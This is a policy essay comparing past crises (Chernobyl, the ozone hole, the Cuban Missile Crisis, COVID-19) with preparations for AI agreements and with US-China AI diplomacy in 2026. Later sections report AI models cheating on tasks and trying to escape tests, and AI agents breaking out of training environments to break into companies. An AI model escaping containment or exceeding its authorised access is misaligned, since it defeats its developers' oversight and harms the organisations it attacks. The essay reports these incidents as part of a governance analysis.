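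Russia did something similar when it suspended New START but promised to respect the limits. A government can withhold talks and inspections as leverage and still avoid an arms race it does not want. But such restraint is hard to sustain without inspections. The US State Department had already warned in early 2023 that the lack of inspections threatened its ability to verify that Russia was keeping to the limit on deployed warheads. If either side suspected the other of adding warheads, it could not send inspectors to check.

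## When has a crisis produced cooperation, and what had to be in place first?

Crises often damage trust, but some have led rival governments to sign agreements they had refused for years. Comparing these crises with similar ones that produced no agreement helps identify what made the difference.

### Three nuclear accidents

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Very little radiation escaped, but about 140,000 people left the area. The US government tightened its rules on training and emergency planning, and the American nuclear industry set up a body to inspect its own plants. Other countries sent observers and reviewed their own reactors. In 1982 the IAEA began offering voluntary safety reviews, but governments did not negotiate a treaty.

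The explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986 spread radioactive material across much of Europe. The Soviet government acknowledged the accident only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout on 28 April. Governments then moved quickly, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). On 21 May the agency's board decided to convene a group of experts. Between 21 July and 15 August, experts from 62 states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, drafted two treaties and approved both by consensus. Governments adopted them on 26 September, five months after the accident.

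- The notification convention requires a country to tell others immediately about a nuclear accident if radioactive material could cross a border and endanger people there. It must say what happened, when and where.
- The assistance convention sets out how a country can ask for help. Other members must reply promptly, but they don't have to agree.

The experts could start from voluntary guidelines that the IAEA already had on both subjects. They also made the notification convention easy to accept. It needed the consent of only three states to take effect, which it did on 27 October 1986, and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* lists 136 parties. Parties can opt out of binding dispute settlement, and they don't have to report accidents with nuclear weapons. *Chernobyl*, a note in the Michigan Journal of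 International Law, argued that the duty should also cover lesser incidents.

Neither treaty covers how to run a reactor safely. Governments took eight more years to agree on that, and the Convention on Nuclear Safety took effect only in 1996. It relies on countries reviewing each other's reports and does not refer to detailed safety standards. Chernobyl quickly led governments to promise warnings and help, which require little of them until an accident happens, but it led to rules for nuclear plants only slowly.

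Of the two emergency treaties, countries have used the assistance convention more. Flakus and Johnson report in the IAEA Bulletin (1998) that no country had yet formally invoked the notification convention. Brazil invoked the assistance convention in 1987, after people in the city of Goiânia opened an abandoned radiotherapy machine. Over the next decade the IAEA also coordinated help for at least eight other countries.

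The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a voluntary action plan. In 2015 governments considered a Swiss proposal to strengthen the Convention on Nuclear Safety but settled for a non-binding declaration. Most of the contamination had fallen on Japan or the Pacific, so other governments were under less pressure. They also had treaties already on notification, assistance and safety. A later crisis may produce fewer new treaties partly because treaties made after an earlier one already fill the most obvious gaps.

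### The ozone hole

In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer that protects life from ultraviolet light. In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, in which they promised to cooperate on research but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987 and required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

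Scientists had not yet established what caused the Antarctic ozone hole when governments signed the Montreal Protocol. The case for limiting CFCs rested mainly on a decade of research into the ozone layer as a whole. The hole made the danger more vivid, but negotiations on CFCs were already under way.

DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had opposed limits on them for years. In 1986 it began to support an international agreement and said it could develop substitutes within about five years if regulation created a market for them. The Reagan administration, normally hostile to regulation, also pushed for a strong treaty.

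The original Montreal Protocol was modest, but governments could tighten it without negotiating a new treaty. In 1990 they agreed to phase out the main CFCs completely and created a fund to help developing countries pay for the change. Countries have since eliminated about 98% of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990 levels.

### The Cuban Missile Crisis

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came close to war. Their leaders could not communicate quickly. Washington took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a "hotline", a direct line for emergencies. That August, they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

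Talks on a nuclear test ban began in 1958 but stalled over inspections. Underground explosions can look like earthquakes on a seismograph, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, and the Soviet Union would accept very few visits. In August 1962, two months before the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and Britain offered a partial ban that left out underground tests and needed no inspectors. The Soviet Union rejected the offer but accepted a similar ban a year later.

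The crisis therefore seems to have made governments more willing to accept an existing solution. Other influences included radioactive fallout, which had made atmospheric tests unpopular, and the Soviet Union's quarrel with China, which opposed the ban. But the crisis also led the Soviet Union to rapidly expand its force of long-range missiles after withdrawing from Cuba, so that it would not have to negotiate from such a weak position again.

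### The banking crisis and WannaCry

After the 2008 crash, governments also built the Financial Stability Board from an existing forum. Wilkinson and colleagues think it helped that banks were failing in all the major economies at once and that experts understood how the failures spread. Central banks and finance ministries could also use emergency powers without waiting for long negotiations.

The Basel III rules, agreed in 2010, raised the minimum amount of shareholders' money that banks must have to absorb losses. The minimum rose from 2% of a bank's risk-adjusted assets before the crisis to 4.5%, and an added buffer of 2.5% brought the total to 7%. Each country has to put the rules, which are not a treaty, into its own law. Rich countries dominated the rule-making, so many poorer countries hurt by the crisis had little say.

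Wilkinson and colleagues report that the WannaCry ransomware attack of May 2017 led to very little new international governance, which they attribute to the lack of any institution with the authority or prepared procedures to act. The attack infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. A security researcher stopped the attack by buying an internet domain name. Britain then reformed how it handles cyberattacks.

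### COVID-19 and the Pandemic Agreement

A more severe crisis does not necessarily bring faster agreement. SARS killed fewer than 800 people in 2002–03, but in 2005 WHO's member states adopted much stronger International Health Regulations, the binding rules on when countries must report outbreaks. Governments had been working on the revision since 1995, and SARS gave them a reason to finish it.

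COVID-19's official death toll is more than seven million, and estimates of the true toll run from 19 to 36 million. WHO's members amended the International Health Regulations in 2024 and adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, more than five years after the emergency began. The agreement is more ambitious than the 2005 regulations, so some of the extra time is understandable. But countries cannot yet sign it because its pathogen-sharing annex is unfinished, according to PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas.

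Governments missed their May 2026 deadline for the Pandemic Agreement's annex. They held a ninth round of negotiations in November, and Brazil's ambassador, who co-chairs the talks, reported considerable progress. News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) reports that further rounds are due in January, February and March 2027. The new deadline is May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Even if governments meet it, the agreement will need 60 ratifications to take effect.

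Cullinan (2026) reports in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* that African countries insist that access to pathogens and access to the resulting medicines must be equally secure. Under their proposal, each country or region would keep control of its own samples and data. Manufacturers would have to accept conditions on using the data and sign a contract with WHO to share the benefits.

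One difficulty is that companies may be able to get genetic sequences elsewhere. During outbreaks in 2026, Swiss-based researchers published hantavirus sequences without restrictions, while Ugandan and Congolese researchers limited the use of the Ebola sequences they published. Negotiators are considering a compromise that would let each country choose between open databases and ones that require users to register.

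In Health Policy Watch's *Despite Delays, Negotiations Over Critical PABS Annex...* (2026), Suerie Moon, a professor at the Geneva Graduate Institute, sees signs of progress because diplomats now understand the databases and laboratories much better and have started to propose compromises. The same collection reports that the EU has shown some willingness to share products during smaller international emergencies as well as pandemics. But after the May talks, the draft contained almost no text that everyone had accepted.

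Moon also describes competition from outside the talks. By late April 2026 the United States had signed nearly three dozen bilateral agreements offering countries health aid in return for samples and data. These deals could weaken a common system by letting countries bypass it. Small delegations must also deal with the choice of WHO's next leader and a reform of global health institutions, which leaves them less time for the annex.

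The urgency of the pandemic has faded. After the September 2026 round, Ramakrishnan (2026) reported in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that some delegations saw no reason to rush because so much was at stake. Wilkinson and colleagues partly blame the dispute over the virus's origin for the poor global response to COVID-19. That dispute explains less of the delay to the PABS annex, where the main disagreements are about money, medicines and control of data.

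### Did cooperation spread to other risks?

At an IAEA meeting in September 1986, after Chernobyl, Belgium suggested using the nuclear conventions as a model for other industries such as chemicals, according to the agency's record. Five weeks later, a fire at a Sandoz chemical warehouse near Basel poisoned the Rhine. Governments in the UN's European region adopted a treaty on cross-border industrial accidents in 1992. Because the treaty came only after a chemical accident, it is weak evidence that cooperation after Chernobyl spread to other industries.

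Chernobyl may also have helped nuclear arms control. In a May 1986 television address about the accident, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev extended a pause in nuclear testing, and he later said that Chernobyl had changed how he thought about nuclear war. But he was already pursuing arms control before the accident, having begun the pause in 1985 and proposed abolishing nuclear weapons in January 1986.

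The clearest case of cooperation spreading from one risk to another is the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty that governments later used to limit climate change. CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, so phasing them out to protect the ozone layer also slowed global warming. Many of the replacements were hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which are harmless to ozone but also warm the planet. In 2016 governments agreed to phase down HFCs under the same treaty. They could rely on its existing officials and fund, and on their experience with the same industry.

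Other institutions have expanded their work. The 2005 health regulations, which replaced rules covering only cholera, plague and yellow fever, apply to any international health emergency, including chemical and radioactive ones. The Financial Stability Board set up a task force in 2015 to help companies report financial risks from climate change. COVID-19 led to the Pandemic Fund, whose grants also help countries track drug-resistant infections.

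The agreements that followed the Cuban Missile Crisis stayed close to the original danger. The test ban reduced radioactive fallout, and later treaties dealt with the spread of nuclear weapons and the size of arsenals. I know of no evidence that the crisis made governments cooperate more on disease or pollution in general.

### Five conditions and four factors

People who study AI governance have compared crises like these and suggested five conditions that make an international agreement more likely:

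- an existing institution with expertise and the standing to bring governments together;
- a clear cause;
- harm that crosses borders;
- political alignment, meaning that the main governments see an advantage in cooperating;
- a solution that is ready to use.

The table applies these conditions to seven crises. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Crisis | Institution | Clear cause | Cross-border harm | Political alignment | Ready solution | Result |
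|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | yes | yes | no | no | partly | no treaty |
| Chernobyl | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | two treaties in 5 months |
| Fukushima | yes | yes | limited | no | partly | voluntary plan |
| Ozone hole | yes | not at first | yes | yes | partly | treaty in 28 months |
| Cuban Missile Crisis | partly | yes | threatened | yes | yes | treaty in 9 months |
| 2008 financial crisis | yes | yes | yes | yes | partly | common rules, no treaty |
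| COVID-19 | yes | disputed | yes | no | no | treaty not yet open for signature |

An existing institution may be necessary, but it is clearly not enough. The IAEA already existed at the time of Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, but only Chernobyl led to treaties. WHO likewise existed long before COVID-19. A clear cause seems less important, since governments limited CFCs before anyone had explained the ozone hole, while the cause of the Fukushima accident was clear and no treaty followed. Cross-border harm helps explain why Chernobyl led to treaties and Three Mile Island did not, but COVID-19 crossed more borders than either.

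Political alignment fits the results best, but partly because it is easy to infer that governments were aligned from the fact that they signed a treaty. A fair test would have to rate alignment before the outcome was known. Whether a solution was ready before the crisis is easier to check, because drafts and guidelines have dates. The test ban, the two Chernobyl conventions and the 2005 health regulations all drew on work from before the crisis.

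Seven cases are too few to show which conditions are essential. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and these cases cover only a few of them. Several conditions also tend to occur together, so their effects are hard to separate.

Wilkinson and colleagues instead propose four factors: whether people see the event as a shared threat or an isolated failure, whether someone with accepted authority can act quickly, whether laws and institutions exist to carry out decisions, and whether the main players have reasons to keep the reforms afterwards. Their list overlaps with the five conditions, but they pay more attention to whether cooperation lasts.

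Whether the parties' interests align matters after a treaty is signed. Once DuPont could profit from substitutes for CFCs, it had a reason to want the Montreal Protocol to work. Drug companies and the countries that supply pathogen samples still want different things from the Pandemic Agreement, and the governments that adopted it have not settled how to reconcile them.

Authority also helps explain why governments handled the banking crisis better than COVID-19. Central banks could lend money and guarantee banks immediately, while WHO could advise governments but not compel them. Authority explains less about Chernobyl, where the IAEA had no power to impose a treaty and got one through consensus.

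Both comparisons cover only well-known events, so we can't use either to estimate how often crises lead to cooperation. Wilkinson and colleagues picked the financial crisis, WannaCry and COVID-19 because the responses were so different. Less famous failures are missing, such as the 1979 anthrax leak from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, which killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and the treaty banning biological weapons still has no inspection system.

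### Preparing agreements on AI

AI meets few of the five conditions. No international body combines technical knowledge of advanced AI with the IAEA's standing among rival governments. After an accident, investigators might struggle to tell whether the model, the company using it or an attacker was responsible. The United States and China are also competing to build the most capable systems. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore recommend preparing some of the missing conditions before a crisis.

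Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to draft treaties in advance. The drafters would settle the main duties and how to check compliance, then divide the rest into sections that governments could select to suit the emergency. Governments could take part in the drafting without promising to sign. Their example is the amendment on HFCs, which the United States and others had drafted years before enough governments were ready to accept it.

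However, governments may leave the hardest questions out of the draft. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest postponing decisions on enforcement, cost sharing and limits to sovereignty. The Pandemic Agreement shows the risk. Postponing the rules on pathogen sharing helped governments adopt the main text, but no government can sign it yet because those rules are missing.

A draft AI treaty could also contain "red lines", kinds or levels of AI risk that governments agree are unacceptable. Crossing one would trigger steps planned in advance. For instance, if somebody used AI to help design a biological weapon, countries might have to report the threat to each other. Governments would then spend less time arguing about whether an event was serious enough to act on. Red lines would work only if governments found out when one had been crossed, and private companies hold most of the information about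 what their systems can do. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore want companies to set up emergency channels with governments.

AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would get a formal role in emergencies and the funding to carry it out. Governments would define in advance when they could demand data from companies or temporarily restrict an AI system. Courts would review these powers to prevent abuse. The institutes' international network could send teams of experts across borders, as the WHO does during outbreaks.

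That network would be useful among allies, but China was not one of its founding members. In 1986, American and Soviet experts helped draft the nuclear conventions in the same room. Giving the institutes more power at home would not by itself give rivals a similar place to negotiate.

Private lines between governments could fill some of this gap. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend emergency contacts between officials, modelled on the Cold War hotline, and regular exchanges between scientists. In September 2026, the United States and China announced a channel for telling each other about dangerous AI incidents. A hotline can help leaders avoid misunderstandings, but it doesn't give them a solution to agree on.

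Some preparations would be useful even without a treaty. AI companies could build reliable ways to shut down a system or block dangerous outputs, and governments could rehearse emergencies together. The Financial Stability Board already has procedures for coordinating during a crisis, which it could extend to financial shocks caused by AI.

### Should governments rely on a warning shot?

In AI policy, a warning shot is an event that makes an extreme future risk vivid to decision makers but is not itself a global catastrophe. Some people hope one will persuade governments to cooperate. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues against depending on this.

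People can explain away a warning. By August 2025, AI models had cheated on programming tasks and tried to escape in laboratory tests, and the supplement describes the world's response as a "collective shrug". Each event looked minor or artificial, and the next one seemed less surprising. Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop, so any disaster we survived would probably involve a weaker system. Companies could then blame a terrorist for misusing it, or argue that a more intelligent model would have been safer.

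An ambiguous incident should change an official's mind much less than a clear one, even if it does more damage. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that advanced AI is dangerously hard to control, which is odds of 1 to 4. An ambiguous incident might be twice as likely if this is true as if it is false, which would raise the odds to 2 to 4, or 33%. A clear incident might be ten times as likely, which would raise them to 10 to 4, or 71%.

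Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to prepare for joint investigations, which could make the evidence clearer. The ozone hole suggests that governments can act before they know the exact cause of a problem, provided earlier research has convinced them that the problem exists. A warning can help even if it brings no treaty. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies created an inspection body, which became a model for the worldwide association of plant operators founded after Chernobyl.

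Another objection is that frightened governments may adopt bad rules or respond to the wrong danger. Wilkinson and colleagues accept that crises have not reliably produced good governance. The supplement gives the example of the United States overthrowing the government of Iraq after the September 11 attacks, which Iraq had not carried out. Some American officials already wanted to overthrow it, and the attacks gave them an opportunity. Preparing a solution in advance therefore helps the people who favor it, whether or not it is a good one.

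A laboratory accident was one possible source of COVID-19, yet research that makes viruses more dangerous was still largely unrestricted worldwide in August 2025, according to Yudkowsky and Soares. The United States was moving to stop funding it, but there was little international coordination. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that political arguments about the pandemic may even have made the problem harder to address.

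Drafting rules before an emergency gives critics time to find mistakes, and early mistakes do less harm if governments can amend the treaty. Governments made the Montreal Protocol much stronger by amending it. But they do not always improve a treaty later, and the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident still does not require them to report accidents with nuclear weapons.

The strongest reason not to wait for a crisis is that it may kill many people, or come too late to prevent a worse one. Wilkinson and colleagues agree that crises are undesirable and call their approach "second-best". They would prefer governments to reach an agreement before a crisis, but think competition makes this unlikely. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to halt development of the most advanced AI now.

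Their disagreement is partly about whether AI will cause serious but recoverable harm before it can cause irreversible harm. If it does, draft treaties and trained investigators could be very valuable. If it doesn't, they will help only if governments use them without a crisis. There is precedent for this, since governments agreed in 1959 to keep military bases out of Antarctica, and in 1967 to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, without first suffering a disaster in either place.

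## Did the AI incidents of 2026 strengthen international cooperation?

In 2026 AI systems broke into outside companies, and a new model proved able to find serious flaws in software that banks and governments use. None of this was a catastrophe, so the year offers early evidence on whether a lesser warning can lead rival governments to cooperate. The United States and China make the most capable AI but had not formally discussed its risks since 2024. By the end of September they had agreed to hold a regular dialogue and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

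The incidents did not necessarily cause this. The two governments first agreed to talk in May, two months before the most serious break-in.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Grok, the chatbot on X, produces sexual images of real people |
| April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview |
| 13–15 May | Trump and Xi meet in Beijing and agree to hold AI talks |
| 12 June | US export controls force Anthropic to withdraw two models until 1 July |
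| July | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face; Anthropic's models compromise three other organisations |
| 8 September | US agencies accuse six Chinese firms of copying American models |
| 20 September | The US proposes an AI incident channel |
| 25–26 September | Both governments announce the dialogue and the channel |
| 16 October | China proposes export controls on 23 AI technologies |
| 16 November | The US tightens limits on China's access to AI chips |
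| 19 November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI announce that AI has found weaknesses in cryptography |

### From Grok to Mythos

Around the New Year, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, including children, and it produced many such images. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and British and EU regulators opened investigations. Each acted under its own laws, and the scandal led to no new international agreement.

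Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, had a very different reception in April. Anthropic said Mythos had found thousands of major vulnerabilities in operating systems and other software, as Chen reported for Reuters on 13 May. Banks and governments hurried to strengthen their defences. The US Treasury worked with the 11 largest American banks to fix weaknesses, and officials worried that criminals or terrorists could use such a model to disrupt the financial system, as Lawder reported for Reuters on 14 May.

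Mythos reached the agenda of a presidential summit within weeks and Grok did not, even though Grok had harmed many people and Mythos alarmed officials mainly because of what it could do. Governments could deal with Grok through their own laws, but no country could protect itself from a hacking tool just by regulating its own companies. The comparison suggests that rivals may cooperate more readily over a threat to national security than over harm to individuals, though it is only one pair of cases.

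### Why the two governments agreed to talk in May

The United States and China had already tried to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, after Presidents Biden and Xi authorised talks at a 2023 meeting in California. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), a Los Angeles Times article that draws on four people who attended, reports that the Chinese delegates treated American concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to US export controls. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the delegations were also badly matched, because the United States sent technical experts while China's team included political and foreign policy officials.

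Biden and Xi still agreed that November that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, advised the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue, but it seemed uninterested to him.

By 6 May 2026 the Trump administration was considering official talks with China on AI, according to Reuters' *US, China weigh launch of official discussions on AI, WSJ reports* (2026). American officials told the Los Angeles Times that shared alarm over the Mythos model had prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel. Chen reported that White House officials also told Reuters that systems like Mythos made a channel with China essential to avoid conflicts over their use. Sullivan, who had no obvious reason to help the administration justify its decision, agreed that its attitude had changed in "the past few weeks".

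The logic was that China would soon have similar models. Just before the summit, the Carnegie Endowment argued that people could misuse such a model to cause catastrophic harm anywhere, whether it was built in San Francisco or Shenzhen.

Mythos was probably not the only cause, however, because some Chinese experts wanted talks before Anthropic announced it. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from the newsletter aisafetychina, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called at Davos in January for a return to official dialogue. In February Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference. Mythos may therefore have mattered most in Washington, although Sullivan thought it had made the Chinese government feel more urgency too.

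Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side, gave a second explanation. He said China was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead, and that he did not think the talks would be happening if China were leading, Lawder reported. This account suited an administration that wanted to look strong, and it doesn't explain why Washington had shown little interest in 2025, when it was also ahead.

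The summit, which the Iran war had delayed, also gave officials an occasion to announce something, but the two leaders could have met without discussing AI. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that almost no US policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI, even after Mythos. Semafor found senators divided, but not along party lines. The Republican James Lankford supported a dialogue, while the Democrat Richard Blumenthal feared that China would use it to steal technology. Given how little support there was for talks in Washington, Mythos was probably what put them on the agenda that spring.

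The leaders' agreement on AI in Beijing was very vague. On the flight home, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails". When a reporter asked whether these would cover biological, nuclear or cyber risks, he replied, "Could be, yeah", according to the transcript in Senate Democrats' *President Trump Speaks to Reporters On Board Air Force One* (2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) covers aircraft, beef and rare earths but not AI. Four days after the summit, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed on a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent nevertheless called the planned AI talks one of the summit's three most important achievements.

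### What the July break-ins can explain

In July a swarm of OpenAI models escaped their training environment and broke into OpenAI's systems and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic later found that its models had compromised three other organisations the same month. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini and Kimi-K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, also acted outside the intended limits of safety evaluations.

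These count as AI incidents because the systems went beyond what their developers had authorised. The systems came from companies in both the US and China, which gave each government a reason to expect more incidents at home. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that about 700 OpenAI agents took part in the Hugging Face attack.

The governments reached their agreement in May, before the break-ins, so the break-ins cannot have caused it. The idea of a channel also predated the break-ins. Xi and his foreign minister had seemed to favour an emergency line in 2023, and on 10 May 2026 a senior American official told reporters that the White House wanted one, though its form was "yet to be determined".

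The July events could still have helped turn the idea into an agreement. On 20 September, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a report in the newspaper Nikkei that the American side had planned to raise cyberattacks by AI and the misuse of AI agents. The focus on agents and incidents fits the summer's events.

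It is also consistent with Mythos, which months earlier had made officials worry about hacking. Bessent publicly gave a broader reason than either, saying it was very important to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. Lim and Kok connect the Hugging Face break-in to more urgent calls for independent safety evaluations and common standards, but the channel provides neither.

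The timetable is another reason for doubt. After the Beijing summit, Bessent said that talks could begin within four to eight weeks, or by about 10 July. The New York meeting took place 18 weeks after the summit. Unless the governments held an earlier round in private, the talks started late, even though the break-ins should have made them more urgent.

Trump and Xi had also planned in May to meet in Washington that autumn. Officials usually want something to announce at a summit, so they might have prepared a channel for September even without the summer's incidents.

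Trade offers a rough comparison, because many of the same officials handled both issues. Trump and Xi agreed in May to create a Board of Trade, and Greer said on 20 September that it was operating. By then the two governments had an AI dialogue on paper and a proposal for a channel. Work on AI had therefore moved no faster than work on trade, even though trade had no equivalent of the AI incidents. However, trade negotiators had clearer goals and could build on years of earlier talks.

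The July break-ins may well have made the channel easier to justify or influenced what it would cover. Showing that they caused the agreement would require evidence that the plans changed after July, such as a June draft with no provision for incidents.

### The channel announced in September

Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September with very different public positions on AI. Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep it "always under human control". Trump had posted earlier that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) said this suggested that he still opposed guardrails.

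The summit at first seemed to have ended without a formal AI agreement, as *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reported on 25 September. Late that night the White House announced the new dialogue and the channel in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China confirmed both the next day. The channel was seventh on China's list of eight results, in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (Xinhua, 2026).

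The two announcements match closely, which is a good sign that both governments meant to agree to the same thing. In both, the governments promise a dialogue on risks and benefits, a next exchange by or in November, and a channel for incidents. However, the White House said both leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese list still uses "AI".

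Neither announcement defines "incident". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. If the governments had copied the convention that followed Chernobyl and agreed to report only accidents that could harm people in another country, the attack on Hugging Face might not have qualified, since Hugging Face and OpenAI are both American companies. If they had instead agreed to report every case of a model exceeding its limits, the United States would have had several to report that summer, and China might have learned something from each report about the abilities of unreleased American models.

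An incident channel has an important advantage over a treaty because it requires less trust. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the two sides need only accept that they share vulnerabilities, and don't have to trust each other first. Xiao Qian, also at Tsinghua, had warned in May that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. A quick message could prevent that mistake, even between governments that agree on little else.

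The new channel will only help if someone answers, though. According to Chen, American officials have complained that China often does not answer the existing military hotline. In 1999, after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the new channel also lacks a role for companies. If companies are slow to report to officials, communication between the two governments will be delayed too.

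The White House wanted to limit the dialogue's scope. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit as a whole produced no major breakthroughs, although analysts valued its new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

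### Shenzhen and military AI

When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, their positions had hardly changed. Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, and Xi again called for human control, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports.

The following day Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This understanding is far broader than the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

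But the understanding is also much less exact. "Involved" could mean that an officer chooses every target, or that an officer approves a computer-generated list of hundreds. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that more than a week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no mention of it in the written statements after the talks.

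The summer's break-ins are unlikely to have caused the understanding. They involved companies' models during training and testing, and no army had given those models weapons. The understanding looks more like an extension of the nuclear agreement, which Chinese experts had been proposing to build on since May.

### Rivalry grew at the same time

Other evidence from 2026 suggests less cooperation. In April the White House accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one to copy its abilities. On 8 September three US agencies named six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of what they were doing. China called the accusation groundless. Later that month Trump wrote on social media, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

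Both governments also turned to export controls. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used them to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice. The episode showed that the US government could restrict a powerful model quickly, but it acted alone and used a law meant for controlling trade.

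China's draft controls of 16 October cover 23 technologies, including some that involve AI models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry gave preventing misuse as one aim. The draft would still let foreigners use Chinese models through websites and apps, and it exempts technology already public. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres.

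The July break-ins cannot account for all of this, because the April accusations and the June controls came first, and the United States had restricted chip sales to China for years. The break-ins also came too late to have led to the May agreement. Mythos is a more plausible contributor. It alarmed both governments and helped start the talks, but it also gave China a new reason to resent the American lead. Anthropic did not include China in its early access, and the market research firm IDC warned that Chinese companies could fall a generation behind in AI defence.

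A demonstration of dangerous abilities can increase interest in a hotline while reducing interest in limits, because it also shows how valuable the technology is. Suppose a government puts the harm from an AI disaster at 1,000. It can accept a limit that removes the danger but gives up its lead, or a channel that costs 2 and prevents a tenth of the expected harm:

| | Before the demonstration | After it |
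|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster | 1% | 3% |
| Expected harm | 10 | 30 |
| Value of leading in AI | 30 | 60 |
| Net value of the limit | −20 | −30 |
| Net value of the channel | −1 | +1 |

The danger tripled, but the limit became less attractive because the value of the lead rose even more, while the channel became worthwhile. Different assumptions could change these results. If the value of leading had stayed at 30, the limit's benefits and drawbacks would have been equal. If each country could verify that the other was obeying the limit, the leading country might not have to give up its lead at all.

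American policy in 2026 followed this pattern. Bessent promoted the channel while insisting that the United States stay ahead, and Greer kept chip controls out of the September talks. In an essay that month, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development of the most advanced AI but also wrote that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger".

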